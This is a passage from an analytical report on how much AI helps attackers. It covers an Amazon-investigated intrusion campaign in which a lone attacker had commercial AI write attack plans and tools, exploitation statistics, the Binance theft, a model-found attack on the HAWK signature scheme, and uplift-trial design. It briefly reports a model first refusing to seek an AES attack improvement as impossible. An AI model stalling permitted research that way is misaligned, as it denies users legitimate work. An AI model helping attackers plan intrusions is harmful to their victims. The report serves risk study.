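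The attacker used old methods against the firewalls. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker got in because organisations had left login pages open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords and no second identity check. Inside the networks, the attacker used well-known programs that anyone can download.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to produce plans, commands and a large collection of small programs in several languages. Amazon thinks that so many tools would normally suggest a well-funded development team, but it found only one person or a very small group. In one case, the attacker gave an AI the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines.

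The attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. The attacker noted that some targets' owners had installed the fixes or blocked access, described one victim's main systems as "well-protected", and moved on to easier targets. According to Amazon, the AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan. A 2026 coding agent handles errors itself, so it may help novices recover from such failures.

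Amazon doesn't say how many of the 600 break-ins led to serious harm. It confirmed that the attacker took complete sets of passwords from several organisations and tried to reach their backups, which attackers often do before deploying ransomware, but it reports no ransomware attack. It also cannot say how many firewalls the attacker would have opened without AI. Criminals were guessing weak passwords with automated tools long before chatbots existed, so AI may have done more to help the attacker after the break-ins than to increase their number.

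### Faster use of known flaws

Data on attacks in general also suggest that AI mostly speeds up familiar methods. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reviews research published around a security conference in August. It concludes that phishing, stolen passwords and badly configured systems remain central to attacks, while AI adds speed and scale. Most of this research comes from companies that sell security products, but those with new defences to sell would gain more from announcing new kinds of attack.

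Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that attackers exploited 141 software security flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (reported by Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Google attributes the increase to the rapid use of selected dangerous flaws rather than to a large number of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee thinks attackers may find AI more useful for studying fixes and public announcements than for finding new flaws.

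AI can give criminals new knowledge as well as help them carry out known techniques, though it is not yet clear how often it does. Zafran's *Google Confirms AI Built a Zero-Day for Mass Exploitation* (2026) summarises a Google report from May about criminals who had a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool. The attack would have let them get past the tool's second login check. Google had high confidence that the criminals had developed it with AI, and worked with the tool's maker to disrupt their plans.

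Data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, allow a rough test. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed the 495 flaws for which the company first recorded an attack in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the time between each flaw's publication and the earliest evidence of an attack.

| Time from publication to first known attack | Flaws | Share |
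|---|---|---|
| Attacked on or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

The share in the first row fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%, though it should be growing if AI mainly gave attackers unpublished flaws. This is only modest evidence that AI mainly helps attackers carry out known techniques, because some of the attackers in that row may have acted on the day the flaw became public, and attacks on unknown flaws can go unnoticed for a long time.

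The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. AI may not be the cause, because the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication stayed at about 200, similar to 2024 and 2025. The number of newly published flaws also rose by 45% from the previous six months, and having more new flaws to attack would lower the median even if no attacker worked faster.

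The release of working code seems to matter more to attackers than the announcement of a flaw. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 88% of attacks for which sample code was public began within 48 hours of the code's release. However, VulnCheck (2026) found that much of the AI-written attack code published for 2025's flaws was broken or fake, and *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that many collections offered as attack code contain none. A novice who relies on public samples may be worse off than before, unless an assistant can tell which ones work or write a replacement.

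### A smaller share of a larger total

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the flaws recorded in 2026, a share VulnCheck describes as stable.

The number of exploited flaws can rise even if the share exploited stays the same, because the total number of flaws can grow. If attackers had exploited 1.4% of flaws in both years, the number exploited would have risen from about 670 to about 1,400. The actual increase was smaller because the share was higher in 2025, the earlier year.

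| | 2025 | 2026 to mid-November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | 100,222 | +108% |
| Flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited ones | 884 | 1,363 | +54% |
| Second row as a share of the first | 1.8% | 1.4% | −0.4 points |

The 2025 count of recorded flaws comes from another counting service, CVE.ICU, whose count for 2026 was slightly lower, at 97,664. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) shows the same decline in its half-yearly figures, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later, so the share has been steady only within 2026. Cisco's security research unit, Talos, found a similar pattern using the American government's shorter list of exploited flaws. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that recorded flaws rose by 105% in a year and additions to the list by 37%.

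Defenders have more to fix, and attackers are using more flaws. The increase seems to have come late in the year. VulnCheck's list grew by 495 in the first six months, or about 80 a month, and by 868 in the next four and a half, or about 190 a month, if the company counted in the same way throughout. A change in how VulnCheck finds or records attacks could explain part of the increase. Garrity's conclusion that the effect of AI had been "real but modest" is based only on the first six months.

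The number of known flaws doubled, but the number attackers used rose by about half. This suggests that a shortage of known flaws limited attackers less than the difficulty of turning a flaw into a working attack or finding a victim worth attacking. But the additional flaws may also be less useful to criminals, and attackers may not have reached them yet. Garrity notes that attackers often exploit flaws months or years after publication, so the share for 2026 may still rise.

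The share is a questionable measure. Attackers exploit flaws from many different years, so the counts of exploited and registered flaws do not cover the same set. Zero Day Clock, a website that publishes both counts, does not calculate the share because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the total even if software is no less safe. The number of exploited flaws is therefore more informative than the percentage, though it doesn't show who the attackers were, how skilled they were or whether they used AI.

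### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance said the hackers had spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered programming tool and the company's internal AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026).

Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered:

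- A day after the theft, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, quoted a warning from Eric Schiffer that it was the start of a wave of AI hacking.
- Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff for letting AI write their programs.
- The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's AI, and that the other steps needed none.

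Segal's reading fits Binance's account best. Schiffer gave his warning four days before Binance published that account, when little was known about the method. Landymore's explanation is compatible with Segal's because it concerns how Binance exposed itself. But they all depend on Binance, which has an interest in presenting the attack as exceptionally elaborate, and none shows whether the hackers also used their own AI.

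This was not a low-skill attack. Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026) reported early suspicion of North Korean hackers, and the FBI has since blamed North Korea. The hackers gained access through an AI tool inside the victim's systems, much as they might have through a careless employee. A list of the tools involved in a theft cannot show how much AI added to the attackers' abilities.

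### The missing comparison

In its 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of each operation. The definition is sound, but nobody can observe how much harm the same attacker would have caused without AI. Amazon observed its attacker using AI for 39 days and has no record of the same person working without it. Its investigators judge, from their experience of other attackers, that the campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That judgment is an informed estimate rather than a measurement, like the 80 hours in the essay on uplift studies.

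Published incidents alone cannot show how much AI increases the number of successful attacks by unskilled people. Suppose that 1,000 of them attempt an attack with AI, 50 succeed, and investigators discover and publish one success in ten, or five cases. AI multiplied the number of successes by five if only 10 of the 1,000 would have succeeded without it, but made no difference if 50 would have. Readers cannot tell from the five published cases which is true.

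The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic says that it chose the "most notable and novel" activity it had found. An AI company sees only people who use its own models, so its records leave out criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Amazon learned so much because the attacker left a server open, and a more careful criminal might have escaped notice. Cases like this probably make AI-assisted attackers look less competent than they are. The published cases also omit people who asked a chatbot for help, got nowhere and gave up, which makes AI look more useful than it is.

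Investigators used to infer attackers' skill from the quality of an attack, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind one, since AI can supply it. The company found both lone criminals and suspected Russian state spies using AI. The suspected spies had a system that automatically rebuilt their malicious programs whenever security software detected them. If skilled attackers gain as much as unskilled ones, the execution account's prediction that novices gain most would be wrong for this kind of crime, but a collection of incidents is not enough to determine which group gained more.

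Closing an attacker's account could provide part of the missing comparison, because it takes the AI away from someone whose earlier work is known. If the British seller had stopped updating the ransomware after the ban, that would have been good evidence that the seller depended on the AI. Anthropic does not report what the seller did next. A ban also does not guarantee that an attacker loses access to AI, since the seller could have moved to another company's model. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it in further attacks for about three weeks.

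## The attack on the HAWK signature scheme: an AI result that was new

Most of the criminals' methods were already public, and so were the solutions to most of the tasks in the trials. But on 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a new attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. This is strong evidence against the execution account, because no attack this strong had been published for the model to help anyone carry out.

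### A candidate standard

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The signer has two linked keys, which are long strings of data, and keeps one secret while publishing the other. Software produces the signature from the message and the secret key, and anyone can check it with the public key. Web browsers use such signatures to confirm that they have reached a bank's real site and not a copy. Anyone who can work out a usable secret key from the public one can forge the owner's signature.

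Quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes now in use, if engineers can build large enough ones. In 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for additional schemes that would resist quantum attacks. HAWK attracted interest because it was fast and its signatures were short. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, published on 14 May 2026, listed HAWK among them. NIST still wanted more study of the mathematical problem behind HAWK, but thought the known ways of attacking such problems "currently appear inapplicable" to it.

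### Sixty hours and $100,000

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and that Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. The work would have cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside customers. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and a collection of published research. One copy dismissed the key idea as unworkable, but another made it work.

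Comparing 60 hours with two years overstates the model's advantage. The two years are calendar time, during which reviewers also had many other candidates to study. The 60 hours are the running time of several agents working at once. Nobody knows how many hours people had spent attacking HAWK.

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. A strength of 150 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2¹⁵⁰ steps, so each lost bit halves the attacker's work. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the new strength of the two versions of HAWK proposed for real use.

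| Version | Designers' estimate | Upper limit with the attack | Less cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 150 bits | 108 bits | About 81 bits |
| HAWK-1024 | 288 bits | 182 bits | About 147 bits |

Anthropic's statement that the attack "effectively" halves HAWK's strength therefore fits the less cautious estimates. The upper limits leave about 72% and 63% of the bits. Even so, a loss of 42 bits reduces the work needed to attack HAWK-512 by a factor of about four trillion.

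Both versions remain far too strong to break in practice. Anthropic ran the whole attack only on HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers had published as a target for researchers. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected time for that attack as three hours 42 minutes on one large server.

HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, the day after the announcement, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. Anthropic had sent them the attack in June. The designers confirmed the weakness and said that simple fixes, such as doubling the key size, would make HAWK uncompetitive. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that the attack had not completely broken HAWK, but that the designers had pushed for maximum efficiency and gone "one step too far".

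### One missing step

Much of the work behind the attack had already been published. In the most important earlier paper, *HAWK* (2025), van Gent and Pulles proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could halve its strength. They did not find such a symmetry, and they wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security. Mythos Preview then found one, and van Gent now thinks that "only one modest step" had been missing.

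Other specialists also call the step small. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), finds no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that choosing the right direction is harder than taking the last step.

Other researchers might soon have found a similar attack without Anthropic. On 30 July, two mathematicians in Bordeaux, Mureau and Pellet-Mary, submitted a separate attack in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026). They had probably done most of the work before Anthropic's announcement two days earlier. Their method shrinks the hardest part of the problem by a quarter, and Anthropic's by half. Another team had attacked HAWK by a different route with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not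 Your Encryption* (2026).

These near misses reduce the credit due to the model, but it still did more than help someone follow published instructions. Pulles helped design HAWK and co-wrote the 2025 paper, so at least one person who knew the scheme in detail had been looking in the right area. The paper had been public for more than a year and described what to look for. Even with that guidance, specialists had not published the missing step that the model supplied.

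Like the TEA laser's short lead, the missing step in the HAWK attack counts as new because nobody had published it, however simple it looks now. A defender of the execution account could reply that the model only combined published tools. But nearly all mathematics does that, so by this definition almost no discovery would count as new knowledge, and no evidence could count against the account.

Green argues that too few people have ever studied problems of this kind, a cause that neither account mentions. The model may have succeeded less through unusual insight than through many hours of competent work on a question that few specialists had time for.

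### What the researcher contributed

The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. Anthropic describes the researcher's input as mostly project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. In the paper, Straznickas and Weis write that the human authors mainly directed, organised and verified the AI's work.

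The researcher therefore gained a great deal. Someone outside the speciality would almost certainly not have found the attack alone in 60 hours, though nobody tested this. A specialist might have gained less, because specialists were already close. Under the new-knowledge account, one might expect specialists to gain more, since they should be better at recognising a sound new idea.

A novice could have chosen HAWK as a target, because it was on a public list, NIST had invited people to attack it, and its designers had supplied a small version to practise on. A novice might have found it harder to keep the model working on the problem. In Anthropic's other main result of July, an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, the model at first refused to look for an improvement on the grounds that none was possible, and it later proposed switching to another cipher.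 The researcher, who was not a cryptographer either, replied with short messages that contained almost no mathematics, including one that told the model "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". But the researcher also chose which version of the cipher to attack and knew that an improvement would be worth publishing, whereas a novice might have accepted that the task was impossible.

A novice could check some of these results but not others. The HAWK program recovers a working key, signs a message with it and checks the signature with the designers' software. Anyone can see whether that succeeds, just as anyone could see the TEA laser make concrete smoke. The claim about the larger versions rests on a mathematical proof, which a novice could not judge. The AES attack is far too slow to run, so a novice could not check it that way. The model took about a week to find it, and two Anthropic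 researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green warns that models are better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones.

The researcher also had a model unavailable to the public and a budget that few novices have. The case shows that a technically trained person can get a new result outside their own field, but it doesn't show that a beginner could.

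In another case involving the same scheme, AI instead helped an expert with execution. In June 2026, four researchers proposed an attack that would have been much more damaging than Anthropic's if it worked, but it depended on several assumptions they had not tested. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes using models from Anthropic and OpenAI to turn the published description into a program, with perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. The program showed that one assumption was wrong, and the four researchers accepted this, as Saarinen (2026) reports in a paper on the work. An expert can therefore benefit from help with execution when the technique is new to him.

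Cong Ling, one of the four, wrote to NIST's public forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". The HAWK result doesn't support such a broad conclusion, but his group had reason to feel outpaced, because it had also published work that pointed towards an attack like Anthropic's.

### New to whom?

HAWK is a fairly clear case because the relevant literature is public and its specialists know it well. Other results are harder to classify.

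A model may find an unreported flaw in a program that is of a type programmers have known for decades. The flaw's presence in that program is a new fact, but textbooks may already explain how to find, exploit and repair such flaws, so counting every one as a scientific discovery would be misleading. Anthropic draws a related distinction between mistakes in code and weaknesses in the underlying method. Mythos Preview had earlier found mistakes in the code of several cryptographic libraries, where programmers had implemented a sound method badly. Programmers can correct such mistakes and keep the method. The weakness in HAWK is in the method itself, so it affects even a perfect implementation.

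For security, an unpublished fact can matter more than an original idea. An attacker who learns of an unpublished flaw can get into systems whose owners have no fix, even if the flaw is of the most ordinary type.

A finding can also be new to one group and already known to another. Suppose a company's AI agents search public DNA databases and find an enzyme system that nobody has described in print. A university team then says it had already found the system, had not yet published it, and had discussed it with the company's model.

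If the university team is right, the result was new to the public but not to the team. The agents could have found it independently, since two groups that search the same databases may well notice the same thing. If people steered the search, they deserve part of the credit, but the result would still give anyone who received it unpublished knowledge. If the idea reached the agents from the university team, the agents only passed on the team's discovery. Nobody can distinguish these possibilities by searching the literature, because the earlier work was unpublished.

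Even when all the relevant work has been published, a model's user may not know whose ideas the model has used. Straznickas and Weis thank HAWK's designers for helping them credit earlier work properly, which they say AI makes harder. A novice would not have that help and could easily mistake an idea from a forgotten paper for a new one.

### Known and novel threats in company rules

Two AI companies make a similar distinction in their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (as revised in February 2026) each set separate thresholds for help with known and with novel biological or chemical threats.

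| Company | Known threats | Novel threats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can carry out the whole process itself when connected to equipment |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model significantly helps, for example, a moderately resourced team with experts to make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes |

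OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. Both therefore mean someone closer to the students in the Boston trial than to a person with no scientific education. OpenAI states the comparison more explicitly, and its 2021 baseline predates capable public chatbots. Anthropic's upper threshold depends on the scale of the damage as well as novelty.

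The threshold for known threats requires evidence about people from a trial like the one in Boston, with a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.

A trial with novices would reveal little about novel threats. Evaluators need to know whether experts with AI produce something new to both them and the literature, and whether it would work. This is hard to measure because few experts are available, success may be rare, and nobody should test a new weapon to find out whether it works. Results from harmless fields are therefore useful as a warning. The HAWK attack shows that a model can find what specialists have missed, but it is not direct evidence about biology, where a computer can seldom confirm an answer in a few hours.

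In the HAWK project, a non-specialist obtained a new result, a case that neither pair of descriptions quite fits. The companies may reasonably assume that a model that can help a non-specialist do this could help an expert at least as much. But there are few experts, and if non-specialists can also get new results, many more people could cross the upper threshold than its wording suggests.

### How much one discovery can change

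The HAWK attack refutes the strongest form of the execution account, that models only help people use what is already in print. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI uplift comes *mainly* from execution, because that claim is about proportions. One discovery cannot show how often AI gives its users new knowledge, and Anthropic chose which of its results to publish.

Besides the attacks on HAWK and AES, Anthropic reported improved attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent. All of these results come from cryptography, which suits AI unusually well because the model can read most of the relevant research, do all the work on a computer and often test its own answers. A novice in a laboratory has none of these advantages, and even with an original idea would still have to keep cell cultures alive.

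The discovery also gave attackers nothing they could use, because no product relied on HAWK and the versions meant for real use remain too strong to break. The unskilled criminals whom Anthropic and Amazon investigated would have gained nothing from it. AI helped them by supplying working code for familiar methods, and the HAWK result does not change that explanation.

The attack on HAWK changes what a safety policy has to cover. Testing only whether novices can carry out known techniques would have given a company no warning of the attack, so the company also has to check a model's answers for unpublished information. That check can't replace the tests, because on its own it would miss most of the help that novices have received so far.

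## Comparing the cases: how to measure execution apart from new knowledge

In the HAWK case nobody had published the missing step, but in most of the other cases a method existed and people had trouble carrying it out. The table lists the barrier in each case, whether AI lowered it, and what the evidence compares.

| Case | Main barrier | Did AI lower it? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser | Understanding a design whose documents left things out | No AI | Laboratories with and without contact with a builder |
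| Weapons programmes | Manufacture, materials and organisation | No AI | Countries and groups that differed in many ways |
| Biology in a laboratory | Making a workable plan for cloning, then manual skill | Somewhat, but no more people finished | AI and internet against internet alone, at random |
| Biology on a computer | Finding and understanding specialist knowledge | Yes, on most tasks | AI and internet against internet alone, partly at random |
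| Coding and data analysis | Writing the code | Yes | An assistant against web search or written instructions, at random |
| Hacking exercises | Getting started and recovering from errors | Uncertain with a chatbot, yes with an agent | Random for the chatbots, none for the agent |
| Recorded attacks | Writing code and adapting it to each victim | Apparently yes for writing, much less for adapting | None |
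| HAWK | No published method | Yes | Attacks that specialists had published |

Even the randomised trials used different tasks, time limits and pass marks, so comparing two rows isn't enough to tell what made AI more useful. But some differences between the rows recur, and researchers could test them one at a time.

### Physical work, agents and quick feedback

AI made the clearest difference in tasks done entirely on a computer, where a model can produce the finished program or design. In a laboratory, it can only tell someone what to do. Physical work doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because many of the Boston participants failed at a choice they made on a computer.

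The kind of tool probably mattered too. Almost nobody finished RAND's harder exercises with a chatbot, but a coding agent running newer models finished them all. One advantage of an agent is that it can make many attempts. If each attempt at a task independently has a 10% chance of success, a person with time for three attempts succeeds 27% of the time, while an agent that makes 20 attempts succeeds 88% of the time, even though it is no better at any single attempt.

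Making many attempts helps only if the results come back quickly. A failing program often produces an error message within seconds, whereas contamination in cells may not show for days. Quick feedback also protects novices from bad advice, because a crash exposes a wrong answer they could not have recognised by reading it.

Models are better at work that a computer can check, partly because developers can train them on it by rewarding successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a press report on METR's latest tests, in which models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

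Computer work, agents and quick feedback usually come together, so the existing cases cannot show which matters most. To isolate the effect of feedback speed, researchers could give people with and without AI the same programming task and make half of each group wait an hour for the result of every test run. If AI helps much less when people have to wait, slow feedback may explain much of the gap between computer and laboratory results.

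### Four groups and a decades-old algorithm

Huffman coding, which David Huffman published in 1952, compresses a file by giving common characters short codes and rare characters long ones. In a hypothetical trial, novices (people who have written only a few short programs) have a day to write a program that compresses a file and restores it exactly. The instructions set a maximum size for the compressed file but don't name a method. Researchers randomly assign the novices to four groups, all of which can use a web search engine with no AI features. One group gets nothing else, one also gets Huffman's paper, one gets an AI assistant, and one gets both. The success rates below are invented.

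| | No assistant | Assistant | Gain from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paper supplied | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Paper supplied | 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| Gain from the paper | 10 points | 5 points | |

The assistant adds 35 points for people who already have the paper, so most of its 40-point effect must come from something other than finding the paper, such as explaining the method, writing the code or fixing errors. Supplying the paper to people working alone adds only 10 points, so finding it can account for at most about a quarter of the assistant's effect.

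Researchers should decide before the trial whether to report the effect in percentage points or as a risk ratio. When people have the paper, the assistant's benefit falls from 40 to 35 percentage points, a drop of only an eighth. But the risk ratio falls from 5 to 2.75, which makes it look as if the paper had replaced nearly half of the assistant's help.

With 50 people in each group, the main result, a 35-point gain, has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points either way, so it is clearly above zero. But the 5-point difference between the two gains has a margin of about 24 points, and narrowing that to 5 points would take about 1,150 people per group.

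Huffman's original paper may not be the best description of his technique available today. An assistant might direct people to a clearer tutorial or reproduce a program from its training data, and both are closer to finding a description than to carrying it out. Two more groups could therefore receive the best tutorial and sample code, one with the assistant and one without. Another group could use an assistant that explains the technique but doesn't write code, which would show how much of the benefit comes from understanding.

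### A matched task with no published solution

In the Huffman trial, AI could raise success without supplying anything new, because the solution is already published. To test whether AI supplies new knowledge, researchers need a second task that is just as hard to carry out but has no published solution. They could invent a type of file with a hidden pattern that a program must use to compress it far enough. They would devise a working method themselves and keep it secret. To match the tasks, they could give experienced programmers both methods and adjust the new task until the two programs took equally long to write.

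The trial would again have four groups, with the secret method in place of Huffman's paper. These results are also invented.

| | No assistant | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Secret method not supplied | 1% | 11% |
| Secret method supplied | 20% | 55% |

The bottom row measures execution, since everyone in it knows what to do. In the top row, the person or the model must first work out an unpublished method, and the person must then carry it out. If people who work out the method are as likely to finish as people who receive it, then 11 ÷ 55, or 20%, of those with the assistant had a workable method, compared with 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, of those without. The assistant would then have made the discovery four times as common, although few people finished. Chat logs could show whether the idea came from the person or the model.

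Without the bottom row, a low success rate could mean either that people didn't find the method or that they found it and failed to program it. But even the full design uses only a puzzle that its designers could solve. A problem that specialists had failed to solve, like HAWK's, would test discovery more convincingly, but perhaps nobody in any group would solve it.

Training data can mislead researchers on both tasks. It may include a solution from an obscure thesis or forum post that the researchers missed, so an answer that looks new may be decades old. For a famous method such as Huffman's, it probably includes many finished programs. Reproducing one still helps someone use the technique, but a test based on that method would exaggerate how much AI helps with techniques that exist only as a description.

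Several precautions reduce the problem:

- Researchers can write the secret task after the model's training ended and keep the solution offline.
- They can change a famous task enough that a memorised program fails, for instance by asking for codes made of three symbols instead of two.
- They can take a real result published after the model's training ended, cut off web access, and see whether people with the model reach it.

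None of these is perfect, because companies seldom disclose all their training data. Running the trial can also contaminate the task if a company trains later models on participants' conversations.

### What the laboratory trial could have detected

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In the Boston laboratory trial, 5 of the 76 people without AI completed the core sequence, a rate of 6.6%. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the trial would have had 80% power only if AI raised success to about 20%:

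1. If the true rates are 6.6% and 20%, the difference between two groups of 76 varies by chance with a standard error of √[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 76], or 5.4 percentage points.
2. To pass the test, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of trials, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, which makes about 2.49.
3. Multiplying 2.49 by 5.4 gives 13.4 points, which is the gap between 6.6% and 20%.

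AI would therefore have had to triple the number of people who succeeded, from about 5 to about 15. This calculation uses a normal approximation, and the trial's exact test would have required a slightly larger effect. If AI had doubled the success rate to 13%, the trial would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 250 people per group.

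The trial lost power because the task was harder for beginners than almost anyone had predicted. That doesn't mean the trial was badly planned, since it would have had about a three-in-four chance of detecting the benefit at the rates the forecasters expected, 12% and 27%.

A study can detect much smaller relative effects when the outcome is common. About 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture. At that rate, the same number of people gives 80% power to detect an AI-assisted success rate of about 74%, which is 1.3 times the control rate rather than three times.

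That is a strong reason to give partial credit for intermediate milestones, but the milestones have to be in the right places. Most of those in the Boston trial came too late to separate people who had made a good start from those who had barely begun. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* described a related trade-off. Researchers can give participants a clear protocol and study manual skill closely, or give them a goal with few instructions and study the whole task. A trial could do both by giving the protocol to a random half of each group.

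Partial credit can also overstate how much AI helps if people do better on early steps but still never finish. Researchers should therefore choose a few early, middle and late steps before the trial and report the results for those steps alongside the number of people who finish.

Even a large trial covers only one set of people and tasks. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* uses collections of earlier trials, including Cochrane's, to estimate how much results vary between studies of the same question, and applies that estimate to a METR trial. An ordinary confidence interval leaves out this variation, so it makes a single result look more certain than it is. One expert warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to a result doesn't rule out uplift on others.

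### Participants, training and refusals

Researchers cannot recruit the criminals they worry about, so they use stand-ins, such as students, who have different motives. Cost can also lead them to use stand-ins. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Pay matters too. The Boston participants earned an hourly wage, which rewards attendance, and a bonus for finishing might have made them as persistent as someone determined to succeed.

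If one group happens to be more skilled with AI, that can distort the comparison. Researchers can train everyone, or measure this skill first and randomly assign people within each skill level. A general course may not be enough for laboratory work, where people need to practise tasks such as photographing an unfamiliar machine and asking the assistant what it does. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience with AI or biology changed how much the models helped with cell culture, but their trial was small enough that it could easily have missed such a difference.

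Participants also know whether they have AI, which can discourage the control group. Researchers comparing two models could at least hide which one each participant has.

Refusals are a problem mainly when they change during a study. If a company updates the model for everyone at once, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the trial measures a changing model instead of a fixed one. If only some participants get the update, people in the same group no longer receive the same treatment. The experts suggested that companies guarantee access to a fixed version until the study ends. Researchers also have to decide whether to switch off safety filters, as in Boston, or leave them on, as RAND did.

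### Expert uplift or novice uplift

Most of these trials studied novices, but uplift to experts may matter more for safety. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a more capable model should help them before it helps novices. A company that waits for a trial to show novice uplift may therefore learn of a danger too late. Some past attackers had training. Aum Shinrikyo's members included people with graduate degrees, and the FBI concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

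The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, a country of 300 million people would have 300 of them, but the expected number among 200,000 biologists with doctorates would be 0.2. The two groups would be equally dangerous only if an expert were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is possible while novices almost always fail. Once AI raises a novice's chance of success above 1 in 1,500, novices would be the more dangerous group even if experts always succeeded.

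This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than others to want to cause harm, and that their attacks would do no more damage. If either assumption is wrong, experts matter more than the calculation implies. Still, the calculation suggests that both sides are partly right, because expert uplift is the better early warning and novice uplift may eventually affect more attacks. Many people fall between novice and expert, such as biology graduates who lack one particular skill.

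There is little evidence that AI helps experts more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of written biological plans, experts' accuracy scores rose by 0.88 points out of 10 with AI and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A reliably larger gain for experts would count against the execution account, which predicts that people with less skill gain more.

Trials with experts are harder to run, partly because experts are scarce. METR also points out that success in original research is harder to define than success with an established protocol. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. Researchers can allow for these differences by having each expert work both with and without AI, as ten of the novices did in the computer-based biology study. Half the experts should start with AI, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

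### Trials in which everyone has AI

Some skilled people no longer want to join a control group. METR (2026) reports that in its early 2025 trial, AI made experienced programmers take 19% longer to finish tasks. When METR began a second trial in August 2025, many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

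In the second trial, programmers who returned from the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because people held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part.

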